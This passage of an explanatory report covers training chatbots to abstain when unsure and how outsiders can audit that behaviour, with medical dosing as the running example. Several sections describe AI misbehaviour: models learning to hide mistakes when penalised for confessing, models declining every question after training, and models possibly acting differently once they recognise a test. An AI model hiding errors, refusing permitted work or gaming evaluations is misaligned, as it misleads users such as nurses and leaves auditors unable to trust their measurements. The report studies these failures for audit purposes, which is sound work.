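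Rewarding the confession separately matters because a model penalized for admitting mistakes can learn to hide them. With separate rewards, admitting a fault adds to the model's total reward without reducing what it received for a bad answer. The researchers found that the model often confessed to faults that its main reply had left out, and that training improved this modestly.

Confessions work better for an agent that skipped a test than for a chatbot that gives a wrong dose from memory. The agent has a record of what it did, which a confession can bring to the user's attention, while the chatbot may sincerely report that the dose was right. A confession also comes after the answer, so it helps the nurse only if the software shows it to her before she acts, or uses it to withhold the dose.

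### When silence is the easiest lesson

In Mohamadi and colleagues' logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 for each error abstained on every puzzle and scored 0. The model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.559 per puzzle when scored with the penalty of 20, so always abstaining was far from the best policy. The first model settled on abstaining before it learned a better policy.

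In other cases, abstaining may be a sensible response to the reward. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on medical exam questions with several rewards for abstaining. At a reward of 0.3, the 2-billion-parameter Granite model abstained on 100% of the questions. It had got 46.8% right when it had to answer, so always answering would have earned about −0.06 per question, against 0.3 for abstaining. Unless it could identify a group of questions on which it was at least 65% accurate, it would earn more by abstaining on all of them.

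The larger Qwen3-4B got 67.5% right, so always answering would earn it an average reward of 0.35. With the same reward for abstaining, it abstained on 41% of the questions and cut wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%. These figures are rough because the test set had only about 100 questions. A developer can calculate the reward for always answering before training starts.

Training can also produce a model that never abstains. On open-ended mathematics, Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no such replies to reward, and its abstention rate after training was 0%. Jha and colleagues got it to abstain by first fine-tuning it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After further reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of the problems. Wrong answers fell from 54% before any training to 26%, but right answers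 also fell, from 46% to 35%. When Gao and colleagues rewarded only right answers throughout the first stage of *KARL*, the model stopped abstaining and never started again.

### One model for every penalty

A hospital would like one chatbot that becomes more cautious when told that an error is serious. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train such a model on MATH by stating a randomly chosen penalty for errors in each prompt and using that penalty in the reward. The model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained with the penalty fixed at the average, 3.6, did slightly better.

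Terven and colleagues found the same weakness and identified one possible cause in how the scores are calculated. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, three right and five wrong, with no abstentions. At a confidence threshold of 65%, a right answer scores 0.35 and a wrong one −0.65. At 85%, they score 0.15 and −0.85. In both cases a right answer beats the average of the other seven attempts by 0.71, so the model learns the same thing. The threshold affects what it learns only if some attempts are abstentions.

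That explanation doesn't fully cover Mohamadi and colleagues' reward, in which a larger penalty also widens the gap between right and wrong answers. They suspect training treats the changing penalties partly as noise. Until someone solves this, ordinary code that compares a calibrated score with the threshold is a safer way to adjust a system's caution.

### New subjects

Training a model on one kind of question can make it perform worse on another. Gao and colleagues trained Llama with the plain three-way reward on factual questions only, then tested it on a varied set of reasoning problems. Its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4%, and it abstained on 28.1% of the problems. The same training did no harm on school mathematics, where Llama was already right more than 80% of the time.

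Calibration learned through RLCR transferred better, but incompletely. On six sets of questions unlike those in its training, the RLCR model's calibration error was 0.21, about half the untrained model's but seven times its own error on familiar questions. It also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. Anyone who wants to rely on such a model's confidence scores in a new field should therefore test them there first.

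### Questions without an answer key

Every method here except the training for coherence and confessions depends on knowing which answers are right. Answers are easy to check in mathematics and logic puzzles, but harder to check in trivia. Terven and colleagues graded trivia by comparing each answer with a list of accepted wordings, then had a person review 150 responses with help from ChatGPT. The review found 40 correct responses that the automatic grader had marked wrong. The researchers had drawn the sample from groups defined by the automatic grade and by which filters released the answer, so this doesn't measure the grader's usual error rate. The main TriviaQA result held after they corrected those grades. But a model trained on such grades is penalized for some correct answers and may learn to withhold them.

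Using another model as the judge allows more flexible wording, but the judge makes its own mistakes. *TIAR* used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to grade the training answers. *AbstentionBench* had earlier checked that judge against human annotators and found that they agreed 82.3% of the time. If the judge tends to accept a familiar but outdated dose, training will reward the chatbot for giving that dose with confidence.

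Longer answers are even harder to grade. A paragraph about a drug may contain five correct statements and one dangerous one, and a single mark of right, wrong or abstained can't teach the model to drop only the dangerous one. Gao and colleagues name this as a limit of their method. When an executive asks why sales fell last spring, nobody has a correct answer to grade against. Developers have to hope that caution learned on checkable questions carries over to questions like this one, and they can't measure whether it does without the missing answers.

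## How can outsiders audit the behaviour?

A developer that trains a chatbot to hold back when it cannot verify an answer usually also picks the questions, penalties and graders that measure the result. A hospital, regulator or charity can run its own test, and much of that test requires only an ordinary account and a set of questions with known answers.

### Questions in pairs

A test of abstention needs both questions the system should answer and questions it should decline. *How do we evaluate a model’s ability to express uncertainty* (hamel.dev, 2025), a short guide for software developers, suggests using roughly equal numbers of each and passing a model only if it does well on both.

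The results are easier to interpret if the auditor asks each question twice, once with all the information needed to answer it and once with a necessary piece missing. For example, an auditor can ask the dog owner's question about prednisone with the dog's weight and then without it. A chatbot that declines both versions is refusing the whole topic, and one that answers both has failed to detect that the weight is missing. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 400 such pairs of school mathematics problems.

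Auditors can also create unanswerable questions by inventing names. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) mixes parts of real names to make animals, plants and medicines that don't exist, and uses language models to invent businesses, products and events. One prompt asks about Storyhouse, a non-existent Hong Kong bookstore, so any details in the reply are made up. An auditor can generate new names for every test.

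The answerable questions should range from easy to hard, because a model that can answer nearly all of them would rarely need to abstain. Bang and colleagues drew equal numbers of Wikipedia pages from ten levels of difficulty. They based the levels on how well connected each page is, which is a rough guide to how often its subject appears in training text. A hospital could similarly sort drugs by how often it dispenses them.

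Testing a system on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions is convenient but unlike normal use. Suppose a system declines 90% of unanswerable questions and 20% of answerable ones. In the balanced test, 82% of its abstentions are on unanswerable questions. If only 3% of real questions are unanswerable, as in the intensive-care database described earlier, that share falls to 12%. An auditor should therefore report the abstention rate for each group separately.

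### Several penalties

The auditor should ask the system each answerable question several times, in separate conversations. In one run the auditor forbids abstention, in another they state no scoring rule, and in the others they state a penalty for a wrong answer of, say, 1, 4 or 9, which correspond to confidence thresholds of 50%, 80% and 90%. Mohamadi and colleagues used penalties from 1 to 100 and a comparison run with no penalty. The run that forbids abstention shows which of the questions declined in other runs the system would have answered correctly.

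Moon describes two checks on the results. If a model follows the stated rule, and the rule doesn't change how confident it is, the share of questions it answers can't rise as the threshold rises. The model also can't decline a question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one. In the 12 versions of small open models that he tested, an average of 13.5% of questions failed the second check, and in the worst version 40% did. When the prompt didn't include the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points.

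A model could pass both checks and still abstain on the wrong questions. To test for this, the auditor should use the run without abstention to compare the model's accuracy on the questions it later declined with its accuracy on those it later answered. If the model gets 60% right in both groups, its abstentions are no better than random.

If abstention doesn't rise with the penalty, the model may be misjudging its chances of being correct or ignoring the rule. Moon tried to separate these explanations by telling models the probability that an answer was correct and asking whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. The larger Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but when it judged its own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed its abstention rate by only 3.4 percentage points. So a model that scores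 well when given the probability may still make poor decisions without it.

The wording of a rule can affect how often a model abstains more than the penalty does. At a threshold of 75%, Moon's models abstained on 35% of questions under one paraphrase of a rule and 10% under another. An auditor who tried only one wording could have called the models cautious or reckless, depending on which one it was. Auditors can avoid this mistake by testing several wordings and publishing the range, though this takes more time.

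### Numbers that need each other

Any single number is easy to game, though people often want one instead of a whole risk–coverage curve. The table below uses invented figures to show four ways to release answers from the same model. The model gets 60 of 100 answerable questions right when it must answer them all. Over-abstention is the share of those 60 that the system declines to answer. The last column is the total score on the answerable questions.

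| System | Coverage | Selective risk | Over-abstention | Unanswerable questions declined | Score at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | −100 |
| Answers only the five easiest questions | 5% | 0% | 92% | 100% | 5 |
| Declines half at random | 50% | 40% | 50% | 50% | −50 |
| Declines mostly what it doesn't know | 55% | 9% | 17% | 85% | 30 |

The most useful system isn't the best on any of the first four measures. One system can get perfect coverage and no over-abstention by answering everything, and another can get perfect selective risk and a perfect record on unanswerable questions by answering only five questions. Over-abstention can also look lower than it should if a model answers carelessly when it isn't allowed to abstain, because the model will seem to have had fewer right answers to withhold.

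The auditor should publish counts as well as percentages. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, one filter with a threshold of 85% released answers to only two of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, both right, and one of 500 NQ-Open questions, which was wrong. Its selective risk, the share of released answers that were wrong, was therefore 0% on one test and 100% on the other, but both figures are based on too few answers to tell us much.

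*HalluLens* reports a real example of a low error rate that came with a serious drawback. Bang and colleagues generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages and asked 13 models to answer them. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Declined | Wrong among answers given | Right among all questions | Wrong among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.77% | 26.84% | 31.62% | 11.6% |
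| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.01% | 50.19% | 39.84% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.13% | 45.15% | 52.59% | 43.3% |

Of the 13 models, Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest error rate on the questions it answered (its selective risk), but it declined more than half of the questions. Per hundred questions, GPT-4o gave 21 more right answers and about 32 more wrong ones, so it was the better choice only if a wrong answer did less than about two-thirds as much harm as a right answer did good. These models are old, but an auditor could find the same pattern in a new one.

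Bang and colleagues count all these abstentions as false refusals, because the answers are on Wikipedia and the models had presumably trained on it. But models don't retain everything they train on, and Llama would surely have got some of the declined questions wrong, so 56.77% is an upper limit on how often it withheld a right answer. Unlike Bang and colleagues, Kumaran and colleagues included a run without abstention, and they found that GPT-4o withheld roughly 53% of its right answers.

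The refusal rate also depends on the task. When Bang and colleagues asked for a paragraph instead of a short answer, Llama 3.1 405B declined only 8.93% of the prompts. These prompts did not cover the most obscure subjects, which probably explains part of the difference.

### What an auditor can certify

A test measures errors on the questions it contains, but a hospital needs to know the error rate on the questions its staff will ask next month. Conformal methods can put a limit on that rate if the future questions come from the same source as the test questions.

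Suppose an auditor has 999 graded test questions and wants at most 5% of future questions to receive a wrong answer. The auditor sets the lowest confidence threshold at which the system releases no more than 49 wrong answers. The next question brings the total to 1,000. At worst it adds one more error, and it is as likely as any of the others to be one of those 50. Averaged over the test sets that the auditor might have drawn, its chance of receiving a wrong answer is therefore at most 50/1,000, or 5%. In general, the threshold must satisfy

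(wrong answers released + 1) / (test questions + 1) ≤ limit

A limit on wrong answers as a share of *all questions* includes the questions the system declines, so a system that never answers meets any such limit. If a system answers 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 40 wrong, it meets a 5% limit because only 4% of questions receive a wrong answer. But 40% of its answers are wrong, so a nurse who sees a dose on her screen faces a 40% chance that it is wrong.

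*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) presents a method that limits the error rate among the answers given and guarantees a minimum coverage. With a 5% limit, the method scores each wrong answer 0.95, each right answer −0.05 and each abstention 0, so the average is below 0 only when fewer than 5% of the answers given are wrong. It then adds a safety margin for chance, which widens as the auditor tries more thresholds, and certifies a threshold only if the average plus the margin is no higher than 0. If no threshold passes, it reports that it can't issue a certificate.

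The method also needs a minimum number of test questions:

n ≥ 32 × ln(32m/δ) / minimum coverage

where m is the number of settings that the auditor tries and δ is the accepted chance that the certificate is wrong. With 35 settings and a 5% chance of failure, the minimum is about 640 questions for a coverage of 50% and 32,000 for a coverage of 1%. Even that may not be enough. For a 5% error limit, a system that answered half the questions without a single mistake would need about 1,200 of them, because the safety margin would otherwise be too wide. In 480 simulated runs, Yu and Liu could issue a certificate in only 150, though none of those 150 turned out to be wrong.

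Several things break such a certificate:

- *The questions change.* Yu and Liu claim no protection against such shifts, and Xie and colleagues write that real use rarely meets the assumption that new questions resemble the old ones.
- *Someone has already used the certification questions*, for example to train the confidence score or choose which thresholds to try.
- *The developer updates the model*, so that the certificate describes a system that no longer exists.
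- *The grades are wrong*, in which case the certificate limits the errors that the grader detects, not the real ones.

Conformal methods can also limit how often a model is wrongly stopped on answerable questions. Xie and colleagues count phrases such as "impossible to determine" in a model's written reasoning and stop the model when these phrases become too frequent. To set the limit, they record the highest frequency reached on each of a set of answerable problems. With 99 problems, setting the limit at the 95th-lowest value means the model is wrongly stopped on at most 5% of similar problems. This method requires no unanswerable examples, but it does not guarantee how many unanswerable questions the rule will catch.

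### Mistakes in the grading

A grader that rejects right answers because their wording differs from the answer key makes good systems look much worse than they are. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 95 of them right, and the grader rejects one right answer in ten. The measured selective risk will be about 14.5%, nearly three times the true 5%.

Grading mistakes can all go in one direction. In the human review described earlier, from *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, exact matching had marked many right answers wrong, but the reviewer agreed with all 64 answers that exact matching had marked right. Language models usually grade better than matching rules. In Moon's check of 240 replies against reviewed labels, two model graders agreed with 97.1% and 95.4% of the labels, compared with 83.8% for a matching rule.

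Hedged answers are harder to classify. "I recall 50 mg, but I have not checked that figure" gives a dose, but a grader may read it as an abstention. In Moon's main test, the model grader classed 20.4% of replies as abstentions, and more than a third of those had no abstention phrase in the first sentence. One model's abstention rate was 20% according to the grader but 1% under a rule that looked for such phrases. An auditor should count hedged answers separately and grade the doses they give.

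The auditor also has to test the grader. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* rejected one model as a grader after it agreed with the expected labels in only 44 of 56 difficult cases. The grader in *HalluLens* did better, judging whether a reply was an abstention with 96.67% accuracy and whether an answer was right with 95.56% accuracy. About 3% of the automatically written answer keys were also wrong. With errors of that size, an auditor can't reliably tell a system that is wrong 2% of the time from one that is wrong 4% of the time.

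### Leaked questions and recognisable tests

Once an auditor publishes its questions, they may end up in the training text of later models. Bang and colleagues found that this had happened to TruthfulQA, whose answer key also contained errors. They therefore write new questions for each test. Results varied by about one percentage point on average across three sets of questions, so an auditor can change the questions and still get similar results.

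Auditors can also draw fresh questions from the day's news, which a model can't have memorised. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six commercial chatbots on current stories from six regional BBC services. But such a test measures how well a chatbot searches as much as whether it flags answers it can't verify.

A model may still behave differently when it recognises a test, even if the questions are new. A stated penalty is a strong clue that it is being tested, because ordinary users seldom write one. The auditor should repeat some of the questions as a nurse would ask them, with no scoring rule and no mention of abstaining. If the chatbot declines 40% of the questions in the scored test and 10% in the ordinary version, the 10% is a better guide to what nurses will see. The difference wouldn't prove that the model had recognised the test, since a small change of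 wording can have a large effect by itself. A model that Moon had trained to abstain answered 1% of questions at a threshold of 75%, but more than 93% when he added "Keep your reply to a few words".

It also helps to test the product that people use. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested the default consumer models of six developers on American elections. For each state, ISD wrote 15 questions that a voter might ask about when, where and how to vote, and five about past controversies or disputed claims. The study collected 400 responses per model and also examined whether answers got worse when users wrote in Spanish. A hospital could use the same design with common dosing questions and a smaller set of questions with false premises.

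### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began a longer audit in 2026. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October, covers the first ten weeks. The team put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People, not an automatic grader, scored the answers on five criteria:

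- *Factuality*: whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence fairly.
- *Transparency*: whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty, cites good sources, admits its limits and separates fact from opinion.
- *Timeliness*: whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognises when its knowledge may be out of date.
- *Consistency*: whether the answer stays materially the same over time and across different wordings.
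- *Civic responsibility*: whether answers on democratic questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation.

The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure, and several gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. The chatbots also named their sources inconsistently, and in a few cases their answers changed materially. One model stopped giving a coherent answer.

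In many of these failures, the system doesn't flag its uncertainty. A chatbot that isn't sure whether a benefit rule applies in Scotland can still give the English rule, as long as it says which country the rule covers, so that a reader in Glasgow has a reason to check.

Asking a chatbot the same questions every day can reveal problems that a single test would miss. If a chatbot is wrong one day in seven, an auditor who tests it once has an 86% chance of finding nothing wrong. But consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate, because a chatbot can repeat the same outdated figure every day. Full Fact can catch such errors because it also compares the answers with its own benchmark answers.

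The audit is less informative about whether chatbots decline to answer when they are unsure. Asking 22 questions for ten weeks produces many answers on few subjects, so the results can't show how often a chatbot is wrong about other subjects. The transparency criterion also combines uncertainty with sourcing, so a chatbot that never admits doubt could make up for it by citing sources well. Full Fact plans further reports over the next year and could learn more by adding questions that have no answer.

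An earlier audit was broader but didn't track the chatbots daily. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed four AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. Of more than 3,000 responses, 45% had at least one significant problem, according to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025). Problems with sources affected 31% and factual errors 20%. The versions tested are now a year old, and the 45% figure doesn't show whether the assistants should have answered, added a warning or declined.

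### After release

A hospital that puts a chatbot on its wards soon has thousands of answers, few of which anyone has checked. If a nurse gives a slightly wrong dose on the chatbot's advice and the patient recovers, nobody may ever learn of the mistake. Complaints reveal only the errors that somebody notices, and people are less likely to complain about a wrong answer that sounds convincing. A falling number of complaints can therefore mean that the chatbot has improved or that its errors have become harder to spot.

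Expert review of a random sample gives a better estimate. Suppose the chatbot recommends 10,000 doses a month, and a pharmacist checks 300 of them at random and finds 15 errors. The error rate is probably between about 3% and 8%. That range is wide, but the estimate accounts for errors that no user reported.

The pharmacist can learn more about risky answers by checking a larger share of them, as long as the hospital corrects for this afterwards. For example, 9,000 of the answers might have high confidence and 1,000 low confidence. The pharmacist checks 150 from each group and finds 3 errors among the confident answers and 45 among the others. Adding the two samples together suggests an error rate of 16%. Weighting each group by its real size gives

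0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%

The sample should include questions the chatbot declined to answer. For these, the hospital can have the chatbot produce an answer that no nurse sees, and the pharmacist can mark whether it would have been right. Without this step, a chatbot that becomes too cautious will seem to improve, because its remaining answers contain fewer errors. The pharmacist should also look up the dose before seeing the chatbot's figure, so a plausible number doesn't influence the check.

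The hospital can spot some warning signs without an expert. A sudden change in the abstention rate suggests that the model or the mix of questions has changed, though it doesn't show whether the answers are better or worse. The hospital can also ask a fixed set of questions with known answers every day, as Full Fact does, and order a larger review if the replies change. It should keep these questions private.

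### What access an auditor needs

An auditor with an ordinary account can measure coverage, selective risk and the use of warnings in the product as the public uses it. But the developer may change the model during the test, perhaps without the auditor knowing. To repeat runs with different penalties, the auditor needs a fixed, named version of the model and control over its instructions. Developers often offer this through a programming interface, but the model may lack the product's search tool or standing instructions there, so the auditor should test both the product and the interface.

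Auditors need deeper access to check the confidence signals behind an answer, because many commercial models provide only text. Xie and colleagues' method needs only the written reasoning, but auditors can't use it if the developer hides the reasoning too. If a chatbot tells a nurse that it looked up a dose, an auditor needs the log of its tool calls to check whether it did.

Access to a model's training data would help an auditor find test questions that had leaked into it. Moon could identify 86 of his 1,000 questions that overlapped with the models' later training data because the developers had published it. Removing them didn't change his main conclusions. An auditor of a closed model usually can't make this check. The developer could search the data for the auditor, but the auditor would have to reveal the questions, so this is best done after the test.

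To monitor a system in use, auditors need a random sample of real conversations, with patients' details removed. The auditor should draw the sample from the full log, because if the developer or the hospital chooses it, the auditor can't tell what was left out. Full Fact reports that the head of Microsoft AI told the BBC there is now broad agreement that AI companies should accept independent auditors with access to their systems, and that those auditors must not be embedded in the companies.
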